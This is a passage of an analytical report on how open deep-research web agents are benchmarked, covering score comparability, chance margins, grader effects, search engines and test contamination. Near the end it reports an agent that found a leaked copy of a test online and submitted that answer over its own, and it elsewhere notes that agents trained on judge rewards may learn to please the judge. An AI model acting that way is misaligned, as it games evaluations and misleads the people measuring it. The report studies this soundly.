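| WebWalkerQA (facts deep in websites) | 8.8 | 27.9 | 39.0 |
| SQAv2 (scientific literature) | 40.4 | 57.2 | 88.3 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 56.1 | 46.3 | 75.7 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 16.5 | 5.9 | 52.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench (long reports) | 33.3 | 18.2 | 45.4 |

About three-fifths of the total improvement on the three short-answer tests came from the harness, before any training. Training then added only 5.4 points on SimpleQA.

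In the last three rows the effect is reversed, and the untrained model wrote worse answers in DR Tulu's harness than with plain retrieval, perhaps because it lost track of the task among the tool calls. On DeepResearch Bench, the trained model scored 27 points higher than the untrained model in the same harness, but only 12 points higher than the untrained model with plain retrieval. The smaller figure is the relevant one for someone choosing between a trained agent and the plain model.

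A general model may do badly in a harness built for a specialised agent, where the tool names and prompt are unfamiliar. Xie and colleagues ran into this problem when they could not reproduce the published scores of their own base model. It could also affect other groups' gains, including DR Tulu 2's.

### DR Tulu 2's ten tests

The team behind DR Tulu 2 used a wider range of tests than most groups. The table gives its scores from highest to lowest.

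| Test | What it asks for | DR-Tulu2-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers that take several steps to find | 78.7 |
| FinSearchComp | Financial data | 57.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | Complete sets of answers that meet several conditions | 57.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp questions on stored pages | 53.1 |
| SEAL-0 | Facts on which search results conflict or mislead | 46.8 |
| BrowseComp | Obscure facts behind vague clues | 44.6 |
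| HSCodeComp | The customs code for a product | 41.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Long reports, marked against a rubric | 41.3 |
| FrontierScience-Research | Research-level science problems | 39.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 31.7 |
| **Average** | | **49.3** |

Training raised the base model's score in all ten, by 5.7 to 28.2 points. The best earlier open agent in the comparison was Tongyi DeepResearch with a page summariser, which averaged 39.6.

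Chen and colleagues say their model scored higher than any previous open research agent on nine of the ten tests. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 53.1 and the best other open agent scored 53.6, a difference of about four questions out of 830.

This claim does not fit the developers' own scores. Xie and colleagues report that QUEST-35B scored 45.5 on BrowseComp and 80.8 on GAIA, both slightly above DR-Tulu2-4B. MiroThinker-v1.0-72B had already passed 44.6 on BrowseComp a year earlier, and AREX-2 scored almost twice as much in September. QUEST-35B appears in Chen and colleagues' chart of average scores, so it presumably did worse in their tests than in its developers' tests. The chart does not include MiroThinker or AREX-2, so the claimed lead on nine tests holds only for the agents that Chen and colleagues compared, under their conditions.

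Even so, the improvement over Tongyi DeepResearch averages nearly ten points across tests that range from customs codes to long reports. A gain that large and broad would be hard to explain by luck or by training questions that closely match one benchmark. However, the two agents start from different generations of Qwen, and the QUEST comparison shows that a newer generation alone can add around ten points.

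The other headline comparison is with general models, which their makers did not specialise for research.

| Model | Average over the ten tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 30.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch with a page summariser | 39.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters) | 40.8 |
| **DR-Tulu2-4B** | **49.3** |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 67.9 |

DR-Tulu2-4B comes within one point of Qwen3.5-397B and within three of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but trails the much newer GPT-6.1-sol by nearly 19 points. Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier specialised agent in the comparison, had already lost its lead over large open models, since Nemotron 3 Super, a general model from NVIDIA, scored slightly higher.

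The near-tie with Qwen3.5-397B is an average, which can hide large differences on individual tests. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.5-397B scores 78.6 on BrowseComp with the discard-all strategy and 69.0 with a simpler way of condensing the history. The lower score is still 24 points above DR-Tulu2-4B's. If Chen and colleagues had also measured 69.0, their agent would have needed to beat the larger model by an average of about 1.7 points on the other nine tests to finish so close. That is possible, since their agent was trained on finance and science tasks, but Qwen3.5-397B may also have scored lower in their harness than in Alibaba's.

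"Nearly 100 times its size" also overstates how much more compute Qwen3.5-397B needs than DR-Tulu2-4B. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, roughly four times as many as DR-Tulu2-4B, which uses all of its parameters. Tongyi DeepResearch uses about three billion, so it needs less compute per token than DR-Tulu2-4B. DR-Tulu2-4B needs far less memory than either model, because memory depends on total size.

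### Claims of parity with closed systems

Li and colleagues wrote in the WebSailor abstract that their agent was "matching proprietary agents' performance and closing the capability gap". The claim rests mainly on BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese test, where WebSailor-72B scored 30.1 percent and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 26.0 percent with its search function. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions, so WebSailor got 87 right and Doubao 75. With so few questions, chance alone moves a score by nearly three points in either direction, so a four-point lead could easily disappear in a second run.

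Which system the agent is compared with matters more. Li and colleagues open the same abstract by citing OpenAI's Deep Research as their example of superhuman ability, but their claim of parity does not hold against that system.

| System | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-72B | 12.0 | 30.1 |
| Doubao with search | – | 26.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 51.5 | 42.9 |

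Deep Research, the leading research agent, scored more than four times as high as WebSailor-72B on the English test and 13 points higher on the Chinese one. But Li and colleagues showed that an open agent could match or beat chatbots with search, including xAI's Grok-3. WebSailor's 12.0 on BrowseComp was also progress, since earlier open agents had scored close to zero.

Tongyi DeepResearch, which came out a few months after WebSailor, has a stronger claim to match Deep Research. It beat Deep Research by four points in Chinese and trailed it by eight in English. Its Heavy Mode, which runs several copies of the agent, scored 58.3 in English, also ahead of Deep Research, but used several times the computation of an ordinary run.

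Closed systems had improved by then. In November 2025, the Wizwand table listed GPT-5 at 54.9 percent on BrowseComp and ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, at 68.9 percent. Tongyi DeepResearch had roughly caught up with a product released in February, but it was 25 points behind the best closed system.

### Reports and citations

Open agents have come closest to matching proprietary ones in writing reports. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* reports that the first DR Tulu outscored OpenAI's Deep Research by 0.7 percent on average over four tests of long answers in science, healthcare and general subjects. It beat Tongyi DeepResearch by 15.6 percent. The lead over OpenAI's agent is a tie at best, but that is impressive for a model with eight billion parameters.

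The result does not extend to other tasks. DR Tulu got almost nothing right on Mind2Web 2, while QUEST-30B, which was trained on both kinds of task, scored 28.6.

Even QUEST's 28.6 is low. The test requires an agent to find several correct facts and link each to a page that supports it, and the agent can lose points for correct information because of a single bad link. An agent that finds one hidden answer nearly half the time on BrowseComp can therefore be unreliable for someone who needs a sourced answer with many parts.

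Scores for reports are also harder to interpret than scores for short answers, because a judge model may rate organisation or insight differently from a human reader. DR Tulu and QUEST were both trained with rewards from judge models, so, as with WebDancer, part of their improvement could come from learning to write what such models rate highly.

### Specialised agents against general models

In late 2025, open specialised agents still scored slightly higher than open general models. In Wizwand's table, MiroThinker-v1.0-72B scored 47.1 percent on BrowseComp, while the general models GLM-4.6, MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 45.1, 44.0 and 40.1 percent. Tongyi DeepResearch, with 30 billion parameters, scored about as high as general models several times its size.

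By October 2026, the general models had taken the lead. The scores below come from Steel.dev's list, and the developers reported nearly all of them.

| System | Type | Parameters (billions) | BrowseComp | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (OpenAI) | General, closed | Undisclosed | 92.2 | Four agents in parallel |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | General, closed | Undisclosed | 91.5 | One agent |
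| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | General, open-weight | 2,800 | 91.2 | Condenses its history at 300,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | General, closed | Undisclosed | 90.8 | One agent, up to ten million tokens |
| MiroThinker-H1 (MiroMind) | Specialised, proprietary | Undisclosed | 88.2 | Extra checking steps |
| AREX-2 (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) | Specialised, open-weight | 27 | 84.0 | Up to 1,500 turns |
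| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | General, open-weight | 1,600 | 83.4 | Highest reasoning setting |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu AI) | General, open-weight | 744 | 79.3 | Manages its context |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | General, open-weight | 397 | 78.6 | Discard-all |

Anthropic reports an even higher score, 93.3, for Claude Mythos 5 when several agents work together.

Kimi K3, the best open-weight general model, has almost closed the gap between open-weight and closed models on BrowseComp, scoring within a point of the best result in the table. The best open specialised agent, AREX-2, scores seven points lower than Kimi K3, a difference of about 90 questions.

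Specialised training still seems to help small models. AREX-2, with 27 billion parameters, slightly outscores DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, which has about 60 times as many, and scores five points above Qwen3.5-397B. But AREX-2 starts from Qwen3.8, a newer generation than Qwen3.5, so how much its training helped depends on what the plain Qwen3.8-27B would score under the same conditions. QUEST-35B is a closer match in date to Qwen3.5-397B because they belong to the same generation, and both have results with discard-all. Qwen3.5-397B, the larger general model, scores 78.6 and QUEST-35B scores 64.6.

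AREX-2 writes its own page summaries, unlike WebSailor or QUEST, so its score does not depend on a separate, larger model. It stops when it is confident in its answer and receives no signal about whether that answer is correct. Its weights and evaluation harness are public, so another group can check the result.

For anyone who only wants the most accurate answer, a general model is now the better choice. The remaining argument for specialised agents is cost. Chen and colleagues plotted average accuracy on their ten tests against the price of model use per question, on a scale that stops at 25 cents. DR-Tulu2-4B had the best combination of the two. According to Ai2, the chart prices each trained agent like its base model and leaves out the cost of page summarisers for the open agents. This makes little difference for an agent that reads pages itself, but understates the cost of one that normally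 relies on a summariser.

The top BrowseComp scores come from much more expensive runs. Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 5 up to ten million tokens per question, which would cost $50 at its list price of $5 per million input tokens. That is 200 times the top of Chen and colleagues' scale. Most questions probably use far fewer tokens, and providers charge less for text the model has already processed.

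A smaller model does not lower the price of a search. At the rates in the earlier section on training, 100 searches cost between 5 and 50 cents with any model. A small agent may also need more turns to reach the same answer. With its limit of 1,500 turns, AREX-2 could use more computation on one hard question than a larger model that finds the answer in 50 turns.

The advantage is clearest for people who want to run an agent on their own hardware. Local Model Watch estimates that DR-Tulu2-4B needs about 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it fits on a 12-gigabyte consumer graphics card, although a long search history would require more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take about 1,400 gigabytes even if each were compressed to half a byte.

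## Checking whether two reported scores can be compared

QUEST-35B scored 45.5 percent on BrowseComp, and Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4 percent. Xie and colleagues, who built QUEST, list both scores in one column but measured only the first themselves. A reader can use six questions to check whether these scores, or any other two in a results table, can be compared.

1. Did both agents answer the same questions?
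2. Is the gap larger than chance would produce?
3. Did both groups use the same metric and the same judge?
4. Did both agents use the same search engine?
5. Did the group run the rival agent itself, or copy its score?
6. Can an outsider run both agents?

### The questions

A percentage on a small test corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, so arithmetic can show whether a score could have come from that test. Wu and colleagues tested WebDancer on 103 text-only GAIA questions, 12 of them at Level 3. Their table also lists a Level 3 score of 47.6 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research. Five correct answers out of 12 is 41.7 percent and six is 50.0 percent, so no single run on those 12 questions could give 47.6 percent.

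OpenAI almost certainly tested Deep Research on GAIA's complete validation set, including the questions with images, audio and spreadsheets that web-agent papers leave out. The table gives Deep Research 74.3 percent at Level 1, 69.1 at Level 2, 47.6 at Level 3 and 67.4 overall. The complete set has 165 questions (53, 86 and 26 at the three levels), and weighting the level scores by those counts gives 67.4. WebDancer's mix of 39, 52 and 12 questions would give 68.6. OpenAI probably also averaged several runs, because 47.6 percent of 26 is not a whole number either.

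WebDancer's 51.5 and Deep Research's 67.4 therefore come from different tests. The extra files may have made OpenAI's version harder, in which case the real gap is wider than 16 points. In 2026, Xie and colleagues made the same mismatched comparison when they set Deep Research's 67.4 beside the 80.8 that QUEST-35B scored on the 103 questions.

Counting answers also catches misprints. The table below converts four rows of Wu and colleagues' results into correct answers at each level.

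| System | Level 1 (of 39) | Level 2 (of 52) | Level 3 (of 12) | Total | Recalculated score | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDancer with QwQ-32B | 24 | 26 | 3 | 53 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| WebThinker with RL, QwQ-32B | 22 | 26 | 2 | 50 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o in a ReAct loop | 20 | 18 | 1 | 39 | 37.9 | 34.6 |
| Search-o1 with Qwen-2.5-32B | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 | 25.2 | 28.2 |

GPT-4o's printed average is the same as its Level 2 score, so someone probably copied the wrong cell. With the corrected average, the 32-billion-parameter WebDancer built on Qwen-2.5 leads GPT-4o by three questions, half the lead in the printed scores.

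A score on a sample of a benchmark may also not be comparable with a score on the full set. Xie and colleagues compared QUEST's training stages and model sizes on their 130-question sample of BrowseComp. They also cut BrowseComp-Plus from 830 questions to 130, the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam from 2,158 to 130, and WideSearch from 200 to 100. AlphaNeural's copy of the QUEST-4B documentation lists 36.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, one point below QUEST-35B's 37.2. The smaller model's score probably comes from the 130-question sample and the larger model's from the full set, so the one-point gap doesn't show that the two models are nearly equal.

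### Chance

Even on identical questions, a small lead can be luck. Suppose an agent would answer a proportion p of all questions of a certain kind, and a test contains n of them. About 95 times in 100, its score will land within this margin of p:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For WebDancer on GAIA, p is about 0.515 and n is 103, so the margin is 9.7 points. Its true level could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 61 percent. WebThinker's 48.5 has the same margin. When both scores are uncertain, the margin on the gap between them is larger, at nearly 14 points:

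gap margin = √( margin₁² + margin₂² ).

WebDancer leads by three questions, 53 to 50. The gap between two equally good agents would be at least that large more than two-thirds of the time.

If both groups publish their results question by question, a sharper test can compare the agents on only the questions that one solved and the other missed. Suppose WebDancer alone solved eight and WebThinker alone solved five. Two equally good agents would split 13 such questions at least that unevenly 58% of the time. The case most favourable to WebDancer is that it solved everything WebThinker solved and three more, but equally good agents would still split three such questions three to nil 25% of the time.

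The table gives both margins, in points, for scores near 50 percent. They shrink as scores approach 0 or 100.

| Test | Questions | Margin on one score | Gap needed between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text only | 103 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| QUEST's BrowseComp sample | 130 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| WebWalkerQA | 680 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
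| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

On BrowseComp, the scores of Tongyi DeepResearch (43.4), DR-Tulu2-4B (44.6) and QUEST-35B (45.5) are too close to rank. The lowest and highest differ by 2.1 points, or about 27 questions, and the gap would have to be nearly twice as large to be convincing. WebSailor-72B's lead over WebDancer (12.0 to 3.8) is convincing, because at such low scores the gap only has to exceed about two points.

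Xie and colleagues say that QUEST-35B matches or slightly surpasses OpenAI's Deep Research on Mind2Web 2, with 30.7 percent against 28.0. On 120 tasks, that lead is about three tasks. By the same calculation, it would need to be about 14 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the scores support "matches" but not "surpasses".

Averaging several runs, as the Tongyi DeepResearch Team did for its 43.4, evens out lucky and unlucky attempts at the same question, but it doesn't correct for a set of questions that happens to suit one agent.

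### The metric and the judge

Readers can easily mix up metrics when comparing WebDancer with WebSailor. On BrowseComp-ZH, Wu and colleagues report that WebDancer scored 18.0 in one attempt (Pass@1) and 31.5 for the best of three (Pass@3), and they print the second score in bold. WebSailor-72B scored 30.1 in one attempt. Comparing that with the bold score makes WebDancer look better, although it was 12 points behind on Pass@1.

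Labels such as avg@3 and Cons@3 mean the average over three attempts, so these scores can be compared with Pass@1. An agent that answers a question correctly in two of three attempts earns two-thirds of a point under either label, but a full point under Pass@3.

The choice of judge also affects the score. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) marked the same saved BrowseComp answers with four graders, a mix of fixed rules and language models, and the highest and lowest scores were 4.17 points apart. On the full test that is about 53 questions, twice the gap between QUEST-35B and Tongyi DeepResearch. The graders disagreed on 274 of 5,064 answers, and in 26 of those cases a judge failed on an answer that matched the reference exactly.

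Two language-model judges would probably agree more closely than a judge and a set of rules, so a gap of 4.17 points may be near the upper end for web research papers. Changing the grader can still change a ranking. When Masters and colleagues did so on τ-bench, a test of tool use, scores moved by up to 16.9 points and the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed.

Scores also depend on how failed runs are counted, since a crash or a timeout leaves no answer to judge. Suppose an agent answers 570 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions correctly and crashes on 100. Its score is 45.0 percent if the crashes count as wrong and 48.9 percent if they are dropped from the total. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents and found none that reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the score. In 31 of the cases they scored, the code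 dropped failures without any visible count, and in 11 it included serious failures in the result without reporting it.

### The search engine

BrowseComp-Plus is the best benchmark for measuring how much the search engine contributes to a score, because its pages never change. Chen and colleagues, who built it, tested the same models on the same questions and pages with two search engines, BM25, which matches words, and the stronger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches meanings.

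| Model | Score with BM25 | Score with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9 | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 6.9 |

Switching to a better search engine raised the scores of several of these models by as much as a whole training recipe raises an open agent's score on the live web (14 to 19 points). Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 points with BM25, about the most that chance would explain, but trails it by 7.5 points with the stronger engine, well beyond chance. The two models therefore can't be ranked as researchers without specifying the search engine.

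The engines differ so much because BrowseComp's vague questions share few words with the pages that answer them. When Chen and colleagues used each full question as a query, BM25 placed 1.2 percent of the evidence pages in its top five results, compared with 14.5 percent for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

BrowseComp-Plus also tested models without search by giving them all the evidence pages for each question. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 percent correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3 percent. When they had to search for the pages with the better search engine, they scored 35.4 and 10.4 percent. Most of the difficulty is in finding the pages, which is also the step that depends most on the search engine.

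The size of the document collection also affects scores. Chen and colleagues added web pages until the collection held about 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times the original number (they describe it as roughly ten times). Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4 to 7.1 with the stronger engine and rose from 3.5 to 5.4 with BM25. The stronger engine still scored higher, which was what Chen and colleagues wanted to check, but its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7.

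A fixed document collection makes results repeatable. Li and colleagues, who built OpenResearcher, and Chen and colleagues both ran GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus with the same embedding model and only a search tool. The two groups got 43.9 and 42.9 percent, a difference of eight questions, even though the model averaged 71 searches per question in one harness and 18 in the other.

Scores on the same pages may still not be comparable if the agents had different tools. Li and colleagues compare OpenResearcher's 54.8 with 36.4 for GPT-4.1, 36.8 for Claude Opus 4 and 29.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those three scores are all within a point of Chen and colleagues' results for models that could search but not open a page, so they probably come from the same set-up. OpenResearcher could also open pages and find text in them. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 read whole documents, its score rose to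 43.6, which cuts OpenResearcher's lead over it from 18 points to 11. The *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* avoids part of this problem by comparing agents on one retrieval system and ranking the search engines separately.

Researchers can't freeze the pages on the live web, but they can at least give every agent the same tools. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEEPWEB-BENCH* for nine models from different companies. They switched off each model's built-in search, supplied one set of tools for searching, reading pages and fetching PDF files, and allowed 200 tool calls and 30 minutes per task. They also checked their automatic grader against people on 200 answers and found a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

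Two differences remained even there. GPT-5.5, which came first with 33.4 percent, ran in OpenAI's Codex program, while the other eight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The published averages also leave out 26 of the 900 combinations of model and task because they have no score, but an individual answer that a model did not reach in time counts as zero.

### Copied and re-run scores

In the OpenResearcher paper, Li and colleagues list WebDancer at 3.8 on BrowseComp and 51.5 on GAIA, and WebSailor-72B at 12.0 and 55.4. All four figures match the Alibaba papers exactly. New runs on a changing web would be very unlikely to reproduce all four, so these scores were copied. The paper is therefore comparing OpenResearcher's 26.3 on BrowseComp with scores that are at least eight months older and come from agents with different page readers. WebSailor was also limited to 30 tool calls, while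 OpenResearcher was allowed 200 turns. The 14-point gap between OpenResearcher and WebSailor-72B is too wide to be chance, but the higher limit may explain some of it.

Copying a rival's reported scores is defensible because each developer knows how to run its own agent well. A group that runs a rival's agent may choose the wrong prompt or leave out a tool, and has little incentive to notice. Wu and colleagues instead reran WebThinker themselves, in both its basic and trained versions, and used Google for its searches so that it would compete with WebDancer on equal terms.

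In QUEST's main table, Xie and colleagues mark the scores they produced themselves. QUEST-30B and Tongyi DeepResearch are the same size and start from the same generation of Qwen.

| Test | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B | Did Xie and colleagues run Tongyi DeepResearch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | **43.4** | 37.0 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | **32.9** | 24.6 | No |
| GAIA | **70.9** | 69.0 | No |
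| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.5 | **48.2** | No |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.5 | **45.3** | No |
| Mind2Web 2 | 16.7 | **28.6** | Yes |
| WideSearch | 37.3 | **54.2** | Yes |
| LiveResearchBench | 56.3 | **74.1** | Yes |

Tongyi DeepResearch beats QUEST only on tests where its score came from someone other than Xie and colleagues, and it loses all three tests they ran themselves. QUEST was trained on tasks of the same kinds, which could explain those losses without any bias in the testing. Still, the largest margins in the table come from one group running both agents, so an independent run of those three tests would be more useful than another run of BrowseComp.

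The BrowseComp-Plus row is a more useful clue about the 43.4. BrowseComp-Plus should be easier for agents than BrowseComp, because its document collection is sure to contain the evidence.

| Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearcher | 26.3 | 54.8 | +28.5 |
| QUEST-35B | 45.5 | 61.0 | +15.5 |
| QUEST-30B | 37.0 | 48.2 | +11.2 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | 44.6 | 53.1 | +8.5 |
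| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4 | 44.5 | +1.1 |

Tongyi DeepResearch gains almost nothing. If the 44.5 score comes from the standard search-only setup, the agent probably lost points because it lacked its other four tools, and the 43.4 score measures the agent together with its harness.

The most direct evidence on re-running agents comes from DR Tulu 2. Ai2's agent led the other open agents on nine of ten tests, so its scores on those nine are upper limits on its rivals' scores in the same comparison. On the tenth, BrowseComp-Plus, the best rival scored 53.6, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), in *DR Tulu 2*. Several developers report scores above these limits for their own agents.

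| Agent | Test | Developers' score | Highest possible in Ai2's comparison | Drop of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST-35B | BrowseComp-Plus | 61.0 | 53.6 | 7.4 |
| QUEST-35B | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.2 | 31.7 | 5.5 |
| QUEST-35B | GAIA | 80.8 | 78.7 | 2.1 |
| QUEST-35B | BrowseComp | 45.5 | 44.6 | 0.9 |
| OpenResearcher | BrowseComp-Plus | 54.8 | 53.6 | 1.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9 | 31.7 | 1.2 |

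Most of these drops could be chance, but the 7.4-point drop on BrowseComp-Plus is too large for that. Changes to the web cannot explain it because the benchmark uses a fixed set of pages, so the cause must be the harness, the search engine or the judge. The drop on Humanity's Last Exam is also too large to be chance if both groups used the same questions, but groups often run only a sample of that test.

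Ai2's ranking implies that Tongyi DeepResearch scored at most 44.6 on BrowseComp, which is consistent with the 43.4 reported for the agent. Nothing here suggests that the Tongyi DeepResearch Team inflated its score. QUEST-35B's lead over it on BrowseComp looks weaker, because the lead was only 2.1 points and QUEST's score fell by at least 0.9 when others tested it. Outsiders can't determine the size of that drop more precisely.

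Which score is relevant for QUEST-35B depends on how the model will be run. Someone who installs the agent with its own harness and pays for its helper models can expect 61.0. Ai2's lower figure is a better guide for someone who wants to use the model in a different system.

### What others can run

Outsiders need the model's weights to settle such disputes. Xie and colleagues wanted to include RedSearcher, which its makers describe as open-weight, but left it out because the weights were not public when they ran their experiments. The table lists what each project has released and what someone would still need to reproduce its live-web scores.

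| System | Released | Also needed for a re-run |
|---|---|---|
| WebDancer | Weights; the paper promises code and a demo | Google search, Qwen-2.5-72B as page summariser and judge |
| WebSailor | Weights | Google search, Qwen-2.5-72B as page summariser |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Weights and agent framework | Live search and a page summariser |
| OpenResearcher | Weights, trajectories, pipeline code and the offline search environment | Live search |
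| QUEST | Weights in five sizes, training data and scripts | Live search and GPT-5-mini |
| DR Tulu | Weights, data and code | Live search |
| DR Tulu 2 | Weights, training environments and code | Live search |
| AREX-2 | Weights and evaluation harness | Live search |
| RedSearcher | Announced as open-weight, but unavailable to Xie and colleagues | – |
| MiroThinker-H1 and OpenAI's Deep Research | No weights | – |

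OpenResearcher's score on BrowseComp-Plus is the easiest to repeat, because the test's pages are also public and the agent reads them itself. The judge is the only closed model involved. QUEST releases the most complete set of training checkpoints, with a separate version of its largest model for each stage.

A model's weights alone may not be enough to reproduce its reported score. In the documentation for the first DR Tulu, Ai2 warns that the model "will not work well" in standard software without the project's own code, because it learned to use particular tools in a particular format. Someone who ran it without that code would get a low score and might blame the model.

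Scores reported under the same model name can also come from different versions of the model. Ai2's documentation for DR-Tulu-8B gives an average of 63.7 over seven tests, while Ai2's *DR Tulu SFT 8B*, the page for the version before reinforcement learning, lists DR-Tulu-8B at 61.5. The largest gap is on the health questions, where the documentation gives 52.8 and the SFT page gives 43.7. On SimpleQA the documentation gives the lower score, 75.9 compared with 80.1. According to *DR Tulu*, Ai2 released an improved model under the same name on November 25, 2025, a week after the original, which probably explains the differences. A later paper that cites "DR-Tulu-8B" without a date could be referring to either version.

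### Why developers take shortcuts

A complete and fair comparison is expensive. At 100 searches per question, one pass through BrowseComp takes about 127,000 searches, which cost between $63 and $633 at the usual rates. Comparing four versions of an agent with three runs each multiplies that by 12, not counting the cost of processors, page summaries or judges. Testing on a sample of 130 questions cuts the cost by about 90% and is sensible for spotting large effects during development, as long as the results are not compared with scores on the full test.

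Scores can also change because the web changes. Wu and colleagues found that changing WebDancer's temperature had little effect on its scores, and they attribute much of the variation between runs to changes in the web. Chance on 103 questions would produce similar swings, so their evidence does not separate the two causes. Still, a page that answered a question in May may be gone by December, or a page that quotes the test's answers may have appeared. A group that re-runs a rival's agent a year later is therefore testing it under different conditions from the original run. A group that copies the old score instead is comparing agents that were tested on different versions of the web.

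Masters and colleagues propose that developers publish the full record of every test run, along with the scoring rule. Their own comparison of graders was possible only because someone had kept the BrowseComp answers. With such records, a second group could mark two agents' answers with the same judge, count the crashes, and compare the agents question by question, without paying for new searches. The records cannot show how an agent would have done with a different search engine, and finding that out would require running it again.

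## When the test answers can be found on the web

An agent that searches the live web may find the test it is taking. Researchers publish most tests so that others can use them, and copies spread to dataset sites such as Hugging Face, code repositories and papers that print sample questions. Published agent logs also contain the questions and often the answers.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured this with three agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. In one run, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a Hugging Face copy of the test, and submitted the copy's answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4 percent of the questions. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran those questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. For an agent that had found copies of 84 of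 the 2,500 questions, that means at most 13 fewer correct answers, or half a percentage point on the whole test.

Their check looked only for addresses on Hugging Face, so it missed copies elsewhere.

### Three levels of leak

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched more widely and sorted the leaks by how much they reveal. The examples below use the invented bridge question from the first section.

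| Level | Example | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| The address reveals a test | A search result's address contains "lighthouse-quiz" | A program compares addresses with a list of dataset sites, exam sites and test names |
| The page repeats the question | A page prints the bridge question without an answer | A program finds the longest passage that the page and the question share, relative to the question's length |
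| The page states the answer | A page prints the question followed by "1932" | A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks that both the exact question and its answer are there |

The first check flags too much. Its list includes common words such as "test" and "question", so it could flag an ordinary page about blood tests. The third check is more reliable. On one set of questions that people had also labelled, every leak it flagged was real, and it found 83 percent of the leaks.

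Most of the study used Tongyi DeepResearch, whose full trajectories can be inspected. Two of the researchers work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, which shares the agent's name. The agent attempted 6,803 questions from six medical tests, including 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the share of questions with at least one leak of each kind. The "question" column counts only pages that gave the question without the answer.

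| Test | Questions | Address | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 149 | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | Under 0.1% | 0.9% |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which revision sites and forums reprint widely. There is no similar demand for BrowseComp's questions, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to it.

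### How much a leak is worth

Suspicious web addresses did not reliably help the agent, and on two of the six tests it scored lower on the questions where one appeared. Retrieving a leaked answer did help. On the 507 MedMCQA questions where this happened, the agent's working answer was right 19 percent of the time before it retrieved the leaked answer and 79 percent one step later, and its final answer was right on 481.

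Wang and colleagues estimate that leaked answers inflate scores by up to 4 percent. That figure appears to come from the 149 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8 percent overall and 20.8 percent on the 77 questions with no suspicious web address. They did not block the leaks and rerun the agent, so the comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. With so few questions, the gap could easily be chance.

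A narrower estimate removes only the questions whose answers leaked. If c is the share of leaked questions, b the agent's score on them and a its score on the rest, then

inflation = c × (b − a).

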